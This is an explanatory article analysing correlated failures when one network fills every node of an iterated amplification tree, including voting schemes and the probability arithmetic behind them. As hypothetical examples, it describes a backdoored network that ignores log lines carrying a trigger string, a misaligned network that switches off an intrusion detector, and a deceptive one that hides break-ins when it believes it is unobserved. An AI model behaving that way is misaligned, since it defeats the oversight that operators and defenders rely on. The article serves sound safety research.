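# Correlated failure when one distilled network fills every node of an amplification tree

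## What is an amplification tree, and why does one network fill every node?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor grade without help. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a neural network to give the combined answer directly, and that network becomes the assistant for the next, harder questions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea from 2016 on, and he and colleagues published the first experiments in 2018.

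An amplification tree is the branching structure of questions and subquestions. A node is a place in the tree where an assistant receives a question and returns an answer, and each run of the assistant is a call. In the standard version, the same network runs in every node. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a defect in the weights is present in every node, including any node meant to check the others.

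Machine learning requires a training signal, some way of scoring an answer. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the first experiments, sorts tasks by where that signal could come from. A program can count the score in a game of Go, and people can demonstrate or judge many other tasks. But nobody can directly judge the design of a large transit system, or every detail of the security of a big computer network. Amplification is meant for such tasks. It assumes that a person can identify the smaller parts of a task and can do the smallest ones, such as telling whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

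### A person who consults copies

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* illustrates the basic step with a client's personal assistant, H, who has a quick but limited AI helper called A[0]. H asks one copy of A[0] to find the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another to choose lunch, and another to balance the client's budget. Each copy does roughly as well as H would have done alone with more time. The gain comes from having many copies and from H combining their results. Cotra writes Amplify(H, A[0]) for the combination of the person, the copies and aids such as external memory.

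In Christiano's ideal version of the scheme, which dates from January 2016, every helper has helpers. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build HCH, because the number of copies multiplies at each level and the levels never stop, but it gives a precise, if imperfect, definition of what a person would conclude with unlimited help in thinking. A buildable version replaces the copies with a trained network's predictions.

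The nodes in HCH can already fail together, because every node is a copy of Hugh. If Hugh has never heard of some kind of fraud, no copy of him has either, however many he consults.

### The loop of amplifying and distilling

One cycle of the method, called a round, fits in a line:

M(n+1) = Distill(Amp(M(n)))

M(n) is the network after n rounds. Amp(M(n)) is a tree in which M(n) fills every node. The tree is slow but more capable than a single call to M(n). Distillation, written Distill, trains a new network to reproduce the tree's answers with much less computation.

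A tree in which every question splits into four subquestions, with three levels below the root, has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes. For example, the root question might be how to defend a company's servers and routers. OpenAI's announcement splits this example into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact; a fourth subquestion could cover staff accounts. The node for servers splits its question by groups of machines, and each group splits into pieces small enough to answer directly. The 64 nodes at the bottom answer those pieces, and each node above them combines the answers to its four subquestions, up to the root. The count of 85 treats the splitting and combining at one node as a single call.

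In the first round, M(0) can handle only small questions, which it learned to answer from people's demonstrations. Developers put M(0) into all 85 nodes and run the tree on, say, 10,000 root questions, which takes 850,000 calls. They then train M(1) on each root question and its final answer, leaving out the steps in between. M(1) learns to produce in one call approximately the same answer that M(0) needed 85 calls to produce.

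In the second round, M(1) fills all 85 nodes. Each bottom node can now take on a question that M(0) would have needed a whole tree to answer. If distillation lost nothing, the new tree would do the work of 85 × 85 = 7,225 calls to M(0), and M(2), trained on the new tree's answers, would do the same work in one call. In practice distillation loses something, because M(1) only imitates the first tree. The hope is that each round gains more than it loses and that the networks approach HCH.

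In Cotra's description, a person at the top of each tree splits the task and combines the results. In the 85-node tree, the network does this instead, because no person could do it for thousands of trees. The person's judgement then affects later rounds only through what the network has learned of it.

### The experiments of 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried the method on five toy problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. One was to find where an element ends up after up to 64 applications of a permutation of 64 elements. Another was to find the value of one variable, given a sequence of 64 assignments of the form x := 3 or x := f(y, z). The other three were to find the sum of a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern, the distance between two vertices in a directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges, and the root of the tree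 that contains a given vertex. All five split naturally into smaller questions. For example, to learn where 40 applications of a permutation send an element, one can ask where 20 send it, and then where 20 more send the result.

A hard-coded algorithm, H, stood in for the person and split questions into subquestions. A network, H′, learned to imitate H, and another network, X, learned to answer the questions. The system made between 3 and 10 calls to X and H′ to produce one training answer. Every subquestion went to what Christiano and colleagues call an "independent copy" of X, meaning a separate run with the same weights. Nothing in the set-up made the copies' mistakes statistically independent.

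The trees were also shallower than the 85-node example. Each training answer came from a single step of splitting, and depth built up during training as X learned to answer questions that had earlier needed a split. For some questions about basic facts, H received the correct answer immediately instead of asking X. H returned a question mark when the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive. That check could catch a disagreement among copies, but not a mistake on which they all agreed.

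X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than with ordinary supervised learning, in which a network trains on the true answers. It used about twice the computation per question but needed far less outside help. Supervised learning took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that, because H was hand-written, the experiments did not test whether people can split interesting real questions, and that a program could have supplied the training signal for these tasks anyway.

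The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at depth d + 1 than X was at depth d, because it needed several correct answers from X to answer one question correctly. If four calls are each right 99 per cent of the time and err independently, all four are right about 96 per cent of the time. We cannot tell from average accuracy whether X's mistakes were independent or correlated, falling together on the same questions.

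### Models that call themselves today

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) was one step in the move to language models, the networks behind chat assistants. It describes a system that cuts a book into chunks, summarizes each, and then summarizes the summaries until one remains. Only the bottom nodes work on the original text, but every node has the same kind of task in the same format, so one model can be used at every level.

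In later systems, the model does the splitting. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The root call receives little more than the prompt's length and its opening. It writes code that cuts the text into slices, calls a language model on each slice, and stores the results, which lets the system process inputs of more than ten million tokens (word fragments). The root and its subcalls can use different weights. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subcalls to reduce cost. Their small trained version, RLM-Qwen3-8B, learned from 1,000 recorded runs in which a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did the root's work, rather than from its own trees.

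A clear case of a model that trains on its own recursive output is the system of Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. One model runs at every node. Any node can launch new instances of the model on subtasks of its own devising, and those instances can launch more. Training is by reinforcement learning, in which actions that led to reward become more likely. The reward for a node with task X is

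R(X) = s(X) + λ × (average of s over the node's immediate children),

where s, between 0 and 1, measures success at the node's own task and λ sets how much credit the node gets for delegating well. With λ = 0.4, a node that solves its task and has three successful children out of four receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. All nodes' runs feed into updates of the one set of weights, and the next trees run on the updated weights. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in this way on invented crafting recipes, where an item may require parts that themselves need crafting. They capped trees at depth 6 in training and at 12 in evaluation. The trained model handled harder tasks than it had trained on, with delegation up to ten levels deep.

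This loop resembles amplification, but it trains the model to act well inside a tree, whereas distillation would train it to give the root's answer in one call. The training signal also differs. A program verified each crafting task, and a separate model, GPT-5-mini, judged the subtasks on a test with long documents. Christiano designed amplification for situations that have no such outside check. His 2018 paper does describe a version closer to today's practice, in which developers derive a reward from the tree and train the network to maximize it.

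*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the same weights for grading. Before a child node runs, its parent writes a list of weighted success criteria, and another call to the same model scores the child against that list. Lyu and colleagues were concerned that if the criteria were rewarded for success at the overall task, the grading and the solving could adapt to each other and raise scores without improving the work. They therefore train the model's criteria against verified outcomes from a program or an outside judge. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, train less of the tree. They applied reinforcement learning only to the root's part of each run, and trained their larger model, RLM-27B, in synthetic exercises with fake subcalls.

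### Why the weights are shared

The simplest reason to use one network in every node is cost. Developers can train it once and run it in as many nodes as they like, while 85 different networks would need 85 rounds of training.

The structure of these trees also isn't fixed in advance. In the system of Gandhi and colleagues, the model decides during the run how many subtasks to create and what they are, so no one can prepare a specialist for a particular node, and whatever runs there must handle any question that arrives. Sharing one network can even help learning. Subtasks tend to be easier than the task they came from, so the shared weights train on problems of varying difficulty, and Lyu and colleagues report that training their model to write better criteria also made it better at solving.

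Each node has its own context, the text that a call reads. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a call opens a fresh context for the subproblem, works there, and returns only the answer to its parent. Two nodes in the 85-node tree therefore differ only in what they read and in the randomness of their output.

### Chance errors and faults in the weights

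Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A call error is a mistake that arises by chance in one call, independently of other calls to the same network, and it has probability q. A shared fault is a defect in the network's weights, and p is the probability that training produced a network with that defect.

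Shared faults come in several kinds. The mildest is a blind spot. In the tree that defends a company's computers, for instance, no copy may recognize a certain attack because the training data held no example of it. Another is a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone may have slipped doctored examples into the training data so that the network treats as harmless any log line that contains a certain string of characters.

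Inner misalignment means that a trained network pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. For example, developers might want a network to keep intruders out, but the network could learn to aim for few alarms because well-defended systems raised few alarms in training. On a live system, it might then switch off a detector. A network with a deceptive disposition behaves well during training and testing but misbehaves when it judges that it is not being tested. It would report every break-in during exercises but conceal some on what it believed was the real system.

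Christiano's scheme aims for the opposite disposition, corrigibility. A corrigible network is disposed to help its overseers understand, correct and control it. For example, if an administrator interrupts it and tells it to restore a firewall rule, it restores the rule, explains why it made the change, and mentions two other rules it had changed.

Amplification does not guarantee such a network. In the forum discussion *Does iterated amplification tackle the inner alignment problem?*, one commenter called amplification primarily a proposal for outer alignment, which means making the training signal reward the right thing. A network can score well on a good signal and still have learned the wrong goal. Another commenter said that trusted trees could help guard the next network against this, but knew of no published experiments.

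Equal values of p and q give the same average number of faulty nodes but distribute the faults differently. If q is 0.01, a tree of 85 calls contains 0.85 call errors on average, and about 57 per cent of trees contain at least one, but the chance that all 85 nodes err together is 0.01 to the 85th power, which is effectively zero. If q is instead zero and p is 0.01, the average number of defective nodes is again 0.85, but 99 cases out of 100 have none and the remaining case has 85. Running the tree again, or taking a vote among its nodes, gives fresh draws of the call errors but not of the shared defect.

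A defect shared by every node does not necessarily make every node misbehave. With the log-file backdoor, only nodes that read the trigger string misbehave, while the others answer correctly even though they have the same backdoor.

A harmless case has already occurred in practice. In their first paper on recursive language models, Zhang and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors. When they let its subcalls make subcalls of their own, its score on OOLONG, a test of gathering information from long texts, fell from 48 to 26. They attribute the drop to the syntax errors, which recurred in the subcalls. The evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on error counts and the same change raised the model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a research test, from 44.7 to 68. GPT-5, which made fewer such errors and delegated to GPT-5-mini, held steady or improved on both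 tests.

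## How were errors in the tree supposed to be corrected?

Every call added to a tree is another opportunity for error. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano describes the problem of building a stronger policy from a weaker one, where a policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs. In his example, a stronger policy, A⁺, compares the solubility of salt and sugar in water by calling a weaker policy, A, to find how much of each will dissolve in a litre. A returns 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and A⁺ outputs that sugar is about six times more soluble. A⁺ needs both numbers, so a large error in either one makes the comparison wrong.

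More generally, suppose that N calls each fail with probability q, independently of one another, and that a single failure ruins the result. The chance of a ruined result is then

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q at 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent for ten calls and 57 per cent for the 85-node tree. A much smaller q only delays failure. Suppose q starts at one in a million and each distilled network fails as often as the tree it imitates. The first 85-node tree fails on about one in 12,000 questions, the second-round tree on 0.7 per cent, the third on 46 per cent, and the fourth on practically all of them.

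The formula is too pessimistic about ordinary mistakes, since a wrong answer about one log file often makes no difference at the root. Christiano was mainly concerned with a worse failure, in which the assistant works against its users during a call. One such call could return an answer designed to mislead every node above it. In October 2016 he proposed reliability amplification, which combines several agents that usually behave well into a group that misbehaves less often than any of them. An agent here is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action. He thought that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of composing a powerful aligned agent from weak ones.

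### Majority votes among unreliable machines

The idea comes from the theory of computing, where the problem of errors in long calculations has been solved in principle. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given at the California Institute of Technology in 1952 and published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes misfire. The parts were simple switches, like relays or idealized nerve cells, that either send a pulse or do not.

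One of his examples is a memory loop that should keep a pulse going for ever. If the loop makes an error on 1 per cent of its cycles, then after 100 cycles its state is right only about 57 per cent of the time, and eventually it is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann's first remedy was to feed the same information into three identical machines and accept whatever output at least two of them give. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

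3η² − 2η³.

For η = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so tripling the machinery cuts the error rate by a factor of more than 30.

The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability v, the error rate after the vote is v + (1 − 2v)(3η² − 2η³), which cannot fall below v. Repeated voting helps only when v is less than one sixth. Above that, the error rate approaches one half even under the most favourable conditions. Von Neumann could guarantee control of errors in an arbitrary network only for v below 0.73 per cent, and each extra layer of depth roughly tripled the number of parts his construction needed. He called it impractical and turned to a design that carries each message on a large bundle of lines.

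### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano wanted the same kind of gain for agents, which may be hostile as well as faulty. He started from a distribution A over policies, which is a set of possible policies with a probability for each. A policy is benign, roughly, if an agent following it never tries to do harm. He called A ε-close to benign if some distribution over benign policies is within total variation distance ε of it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For instance, if A gives non-benign policies a total probability of 1 per cent, its distance from any distribution over benign policies is at least 0.01, because such a distribution gives them zero probability.

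Christiano read the definition as a mixture in which a draw from A yields an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. This reading is cautious because it treats whatever isn't known to be good as adversarial. The task is to use A to build a new distribution, A⁺, that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε.

For a single decision, his procedure works as follows:

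1. Draw three agents from A.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each agent propose an action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
5. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

With ε = 0.01, all three agents are aligned in about 97 per cent of groups, and the group chooses an aligned action. Two or more are adversarial in about 0.03 per cent of groups, which Christiano counted as lost. The remaining 2.9 per cent or so contain exactly one adversary. If these groups chose among the proposals at random, the adversary would win a third of the time, and the failure rate would be about 1 per cent, the same as for a single agent. The group can therefore improve on a single agent only if the two aligned agents can recognize each other or tell a good action from a bad one.

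If the aligned agents always succeed, each approves both sound proposals and rejects the harmful one. Each sound proposal then has at least two votes, and the harmful one loses because it has at most its author's vote. The group fails only when it contains two or more adversaries. The probability of this is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as in the vote among machines. This is Christiano's best case, a reduction from ε to the order of ε². If a lone adversary instead causes a failure in one of every ten groups that contain it, and ε is 1 per cent, the group's failure rate is about 0.32 per cent, roughly a third of a single agent's. The developers can repeat the procedure by treating each group of three as a single agent and combining three groups.

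Christiano included the vote in the code for ALBA, an early version of his training scheme. It runs just before the step that builds the HCH-like tree, so each node in the tree is more reliable than a single agent. In the 85-node example with independent failures of 1 per cent per call, a perfect vote at each node would cut the chance of a ruined tree from 57 to about 2.5 per cent. Because of the vote, Christiano moved one issue in the code's to-do list from "will fail" to "needs improvement".

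### When one decision follows another

Many tasks take a series of actions, and a new vote at each step may not be enough. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must reorganize a company's network over a week. Each proposes the first step of its own plan. All three plans are good but different, so once the group takes A's first step, it depends on A. If A fails on Wednesday, B and C can't simply take over, because they don't have the rest of A's plan or the reasons for it.

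Christiano's answer was to also require that the agents be able to jointly build a state that serves the same purpose as any private state one of them could build, such as a plan or a set of working notes. If one agent then fails, the others can continue from the shared version. It would also be enough if any two agents could build such a state together and the third could arbitrate if they later disagreed. Christiano gave no method for producing a shared state, but noted that voting on sequences of actions depends on one.

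### Why this is harder than running a program three times

Ordinary redundant computing relies on there being one right answer. Uncorrupted runs all produce it, so a program can find the majority by checking which outputs are identical. But three agents that each draft a report or design a network may produce three different outputs, all good. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad answer, where the policy picks one of the 100 at random. If the agents with good answers cannot agree, there may be no way to tell a good answer from the bad one, and the failure rate can never drop below 1 per cent. The discussion in step 2 is meant to prevent this by giving the agents a chance to settle on one good answer.

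The scheme also assumes that the agents are about equally able. Christiano's counterexample is a group of two friendly humans and one malicious superintelligence, which would probably have far more influence than its single vote gives it. Drawing three agents makes it nearly three times as likely that at least one is adversarial, so if a single adversary can persuade the others, the vote makes the system less safe than one agent alone. Even an adversary that cannot get its own proposal through can break the tie between the two sound proposals in the approval vote above by approving one of them. Aligned agents of equal ability can counter this by favouring the better proposal, but not if the adversary is much cleverer and picks the proposal with a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

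The last difference is that correcting errors uses up the agents' time. Running a program three times takes three times as much computation, but each run is as good as before. Agents in a group must read, criticize and argue about one another's proposals. If they have a fixed limit, such as a day, this leaves less time to think about the problem itself, so each agent is weaker than it would have been alone. Christiano said it was unclear whether one could make up the loss.

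### The condition for progress

Because of that loss, the two kinds of amplification work against each other. Building a tree makes the system more capable but less reliable, and voting does the opposite. Developers need a way to alternate them that improves both capability and reliability.

Christiano described the trade with four quantities. One step of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by a factor R and lowers capability by an amount Δ. One step of capability amplification raises capability by an amount Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by a factor R′. Progress is possible if

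Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up to regain a unit of reliability. Logarithms appear because failure rates multiply from step to step, while capability adds in this simple model.

Suppose a tree of 85 nodes adds 3 units of capability and multiplies a small failure rate by 85, while a vote removes 1 unit of capability and divides the failure rate by 10. In base-10 logarithms, the left side of the condition is 3/1.93, or about 1.55, and the right side is 1/1, so the condition holds. One tree-building step followed by two votes leaves the system 1 unit more capable, with a failure rate 85% of what it was. If each vote removed 2 units of capability instead, the right side would be 2 and the condition would fail. The two votes needed to restore reliability would remove 4 units, more than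 the tree had added.

In the best case, a vote reduces the failure rate from ε to about 3ε², and the condition is almost sure to hold once ε is small enough. R is then about 1/(3ε), so a vote divides a failure rate of 1 per cent by about 33 and one of 0.01 per cent by about 3,300, while the tree's R′ stays roughly the same. Christiano thought it more likely that a vote would reduce failures by a fixed factor, since real agents would be imperfect at reaching agreement and at spotting bad proposals. He considered the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing", and added that the procedure must also be efficient enough to use in training. The reliability of the person at the start and of the learning method limits how low the failure rate can go, however many votes developers hold.

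He thought some form of reliability amplification was necessary whenever the next network learns by imitating the tree, because reliability would otherwise fall with every round. Training purely by reward is partly protected from the overseer's errors. If the overseer that assigns the rewards fails 1 per cent of the time, the expected reward for an action shifts by only about 0.01, so a network that maximizes reward should still avoid a very bad action. This protection depends on the failures being random, because an overseer that always overrates the same bad action would teach the network to take it.

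### Three separate draws

The ε² in the best case comes from multiplying the chance that one agent is adversarial by the chance that another is. This is valid only if whether one agent is adversarial is independent of whether another is. Christiano's set-up assumes this independence by drawing the three agents separately from a distribution over policies.

Whether three calls to one network count as three separate draws depends on where ε comes from. If ε is the call error rate q, they do, and the arithmetic holds. If ε is p, the chance of a shared fault, the draw took place once, in training, and developers would need to train three networks to get three draws. Christiano's wording makes this difference easy to miss because he uses "policies" and "distributions over policies" interchangeably, on the ground that averaging turns a distribution into a single policy. An averaged policy would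 behave badly on a random 1 per cent of its runs, whereas a network that picked up a bad goal in training has that goal on every run.

Von Neumann explicitly relied on the same premise. His three machines were identical in design, which did no harm because he assumed that each part misfired independently of the other parts and of the network's state. He said it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another, but chose the simpler assumption. Without independence, his guarantee for a single vote weakens to an error rate of at most v + 3η, which is larger than each machine's own error rate, η. In his design with bundles of lines, he noticed that three lines branching from one line always carry the same signal, so a vote among them corrects nothing. He therefore added a component that shuffles the lines before the next set of votes, so that each vote would combine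 lines with different origins. He warned that without this shuffling a machine might amplify its errors instead of cancelling them.

A reader of Christiano's proposal asked whether the mechanism relied on independent results, since "You can't take 3 identical agents and combine them usefully." Christiano answered yes, and referred to his definition of ε-closeness, in which a benign policy has to be benign on all inputs. Under that definition, a network with the log-file backdoor is not benign, even though its trigger string is rare. If every draw from A yields this network, A is at distance 1 from benign, the greatest distance possible. Christiano assigned failures on rare inputs to a separate problem, security amplification.

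Another reader considered what happens if the chance of failure varies from question to question. The scheme makes matters worse on questions where agents are very likely to fail. If each of three independent voters fails on a question 90 per cent of the time, the majority fails about 97 per cent of the time. The reader concluded that ε had to describe something about an agent's motives that does not depend on the input, and asked where such a failure could come from. If the first agents handle only inputs so small that they are always corrigible, and each round of amplification preserves this, there should be no failures left for a vote to remove.

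Christiano takes ε as given without explaining what causes it. A bad motive that is present whatever the input most likely comes from an accident of training, which affects the network's weights. If every node runs the same network, all three voters have those weights, so they would probably share the kind of failure the vote was designed to correct.

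## What does voting achieve when every voter has the same weights?

Suppose each question that reaches a node is decided by majority vote among three calls. This is simpler than Christiano's approval vote, but the arithmetic is the same in the best case. Let the chance of a shared fault, p, and the chance of a call error, q, both be 1 per cent. Assume for now that a faulty network is wrong on every call.

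If developers train a separate network for each voter, a vote is wrong when its network is faulty, or when the network is sound but errs on that call. The probability of a wrong vote is

r = p + (1 − p)q = 0.0199.

If the three training runs are independent, so are the votes, and the majority is wrong with probability 3r² − 2r³, about 0.12 per cent. Voting then cuts the node's failure rate by a factor of 17.

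Now suppose developers train one network and run it three times. With probability p the network is faulty and all three votes are wrong. With probability 1 − p it is sound, and the majority is wrong only if at least two calls err by chance. So

P(node fails) = p + (1 − p)(3q² − 2q³).

With the same figures this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000298, or 1.03 per cent, which is still about half the failure rate of a single call. More votes shrink the second term towards zero, provided q is below one half, but they don't change the first, so the failure rate can't fall below p.

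The three calls are separate runs and are independent given the weights. But nobody knows whether the weights are sound, so an error in one call is evidence that the others will err too. In the example, the chance that a second call is wrong rises from 2 to 51 per cent if the first is wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the difference between the two kinds of probability. They consider safety systems such as the one at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. One channel is complex and will sometimes fail, like a network with call errors. The other is so simple that it may have no design faults. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and the simple one has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The multiplication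 is valid because learning that the simple channel is imperfect would not change the probability that the complex one fails on a given demand, whereas it would change that probability a great deal if both channels used the same network.

### Would a different voting rule help?

The three-vote formula counts any two wrong votes as a wrong result. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, point out that this is certain only when there are two possible answers, because then all wrong answers agree. When there are many possible answers, two chance errors will often differ, and the node can detect that it has no majority and try again. This makes call errors less harmful but gives no protection against a fault that produces the same wrong answer each time. Even different models often agree on wrong answers. In *Do Large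 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Developers could also change how many approvals an action needs. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied yes-or-no screening tasks with 174,384 votes from 28 language models. Choosing the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, instead of using a simple majority, reduced losses by about 16 per cent. But if a shared fault makes every copy approve a harmful action, the action passes even when approval must be unanimous.

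Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any procedure that selects one of the voters' answers must fail when all the answers are wrong. Chen models this with a common shock that, with probability π, makes all m voters err together. Otherwise each voter errs independently with probability α₀. The chance that all are wrong is π + (1 − π)α₀^m, which falls towards a floor of π as m grows. This is the model used here, with π written as p and α₀ as q.

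### Voting in the 85-node tree

To extend the calculation to the whole tree, assume that one wrong node spoils the answer at the root and that a faulty network is wrong in every node. Keep p and q at 1 per cent. One shared network without voting fails with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.99^85) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.574 = 57.9%.

With three votes at each node, a sound network gets a node wrong with probability 0.000298, and the tree fails with probability

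0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.999702^85) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0250 = 3.5%.

Developers could instead train three networks independently and give each one a fixed voting slot, so that the same three networks vote in every node. There are three cases:

- No network is faulty (97.03 per cent). Only call errors matter, and the tree fails 2.5 per cent of the time.
- Exactly one is faulty (2.94 per cent). It casts a wrong vote in every node, so both other votes must be right every time. All 170 of those calls are right with probability 0.99^170, or 18.1 per cent, and the tree fails the other 81.9 per cent of the time.
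- Two or three are faulty (0.03 per cent). The tree always fails.

Weighting each failure rate by the probability of its case gives 2.43 + 2.41 + 0.03, or about 4.9 per cent, so the three networks do worse than one. Training three makes it almost three times as likely that at least one is faulty, and one faulty voter leaves the tree with no protection against call errors.

The result reverses when call errors are rare. If q is 0.01 per cent, voting makes call errors negligible in a sound shared network, and the tree fails about 1.0 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of p. With three networks, one faulty voter now does little harm, since the other 170 calls are all right 98.3 per cent of the time. The tree fails with probability

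0.0294 × 0.0169 + 0.0003 = 0.08%,

where the case with no faulty network contributes too little to show.

With one network, the chance that a fault makes the tree fail is p. With three, it is roughly 3p times the chance that the tree fails when one voter is always wrong. Three networks are therefore better when the tree's chance of failing with one such voter is below about one third, almost regardless of p. In the 85-node tree, this happens when q is below about 0.24 per cent, or one call in 420. In a tree ten times as large, call errors would need to be about ten times rarer.

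Developers can also combine the two approaches, using copies of each network to reduce call errors and separate networks to reduce shared faults. Each of the three networks answers a question three times and casts the majority of its own answers as one vote. With q at 1 per cent, this reduces the tree's failure rate from 4.9 to about 0.18 per cent. Nine votes from a single network could not reduce it below 1 per cent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses a two-stage vote of this kind, in which each family of related models gets one vote regardless of its size.

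### When sharing a network makes the tree safer

Without a vote, correlation has the opposite effect. If call errors never happen and each node runs a separately trained network, the chance that at least one of the 85 networks is faulty is 57 per cent, as it was for call errors. If one network fills every node instead, the chance is 1 per cent.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives general bounds for a chain in which every step must be right. The chain fails at least as often as its worst step, and at most as often as the steps' failure rates added together. For 85 nodes with a 1 per cent risk each, the chain's failure rate is therefore between 1 and 85 per cent. It is 57 per cent if the nodes fail independently, and drops to the minimum of 1 per cent when they all fail together, as they do with shared weights.

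Within a node, two correct votes can outvote a faulty one, so voting works better when the three networks fail separately. But the tree needs a correct result from every node, so it also helps if failures in different nodes coincide. Using the same three networks in every node meets both conditions. Using a new network for each of the 255 votes meets only the first, because each of the 85 groups of three has its own chance of containing two faulty networks.

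With p at 1 per cent, the chance that the tree fails is:

| Arrangement | q = 1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no vote | 57.9% | 1.8% |
| 85 networks, one per node, no vote | 81.9% | 57.8% |
| One network, three votes per node | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Three networks, reused in every node | 4.9% | 0.08% |
| 255 networks, one for every vote | 9.5% | 2.6% |

At both error rates, complete independence, which is closest to Christiano's separate draws, is worse than a single shared network with voting. At the lower error rate, it is also worse than the shared network without voting.

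This depends heavily on the assumption that one wrong node does as much damage as 85 wrong nodes. Suppose instead that it took more than ten wrong nodes to spoil the root, with no call errors and no voting. Then 85 separate networks would fail about one time in a billion, while a shared network would still fail 1 per cent of the time.

### Faults that only some questions trigger

Blind spots and backdoors make a network wrong on only some questions, rather than on every question as assumed so far. A theory from software engineering fits these faults better. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority vote of the programs' outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why such programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

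They define θ(x) as the proportion of all the versions that programmers might write that would fail on input x. Two versions chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system receives gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The term E[θ]² is the square of the average failure rate, which would be the chance of a joint failure if failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it adds to that chance. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult. For example, if every version fails on the same 1 per cent of inputs and on no others, the average failure rate is 1 per cent. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01 per cent of inputs, but they do so on 1 per cent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood,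 2004) expresses the same result as a conditional probability. Once one version has failed, the other fails with probability E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], because the first failure suggests that the input is hard.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they tried hypothetical values. In one case, every version was right on about 99 per cent of inputs, and between 1 and 10 per cent of versions failed on each of the rest. A single version failed on an average of two in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it took seventeen.

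More votes help on inputs where θ(x) is below one half and hurt where it is above. As the number of versions grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which most versions fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions did better than any larger number. In another, 60 per cent of versions failed on a certain set of inputs, and every pair of versions added to the vote made the system less reliable.

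The same mathematics applies to copies of one network if θ(x) is the chance that a single call errs on question x. Aksu proves a version that covers both weights and questions by conditioning on everything the voters share. With unlimited votes, the failure rate becomes the probability that these shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below one half. If they never do, the failure rate has no floor above zero. On a question that a network gets wrong 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three calls fails 35 per cent of the time, and one of 101 calls fails about 2 per cent of the time.

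Copies of one network fail together at least as often, on average, as networks trained separately by the same method. Suppose each network always fails on 10 of 1,000 equally common kinds of question and never on the others. Two copies fail together on 1 per cent of questions. Two separately trained networks fail together on 0.01 per cent if the kinds each one fails on are random, and on about 0.5 per cent if five of the ten come from gaps in the training data that both networks share.

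A blind spot can be much worse for a tree than you would expect from the 1 per cent floor. Suppose the network is certain to have a blind spot covering 1 per cent of the questions that reach the nodes. If the questions in a tree are unrelated, at least one node receives a question from the blind spot in 57 per cent of trees. Every copy that votes on that question is wrong, so adding votes does not help. Sharing a network does not protect the chain here, because each new question is another chance to hit the blind spot. If the questions in a tree are similar, the blind spot affects fewer trees but more nodes in each affected tree.

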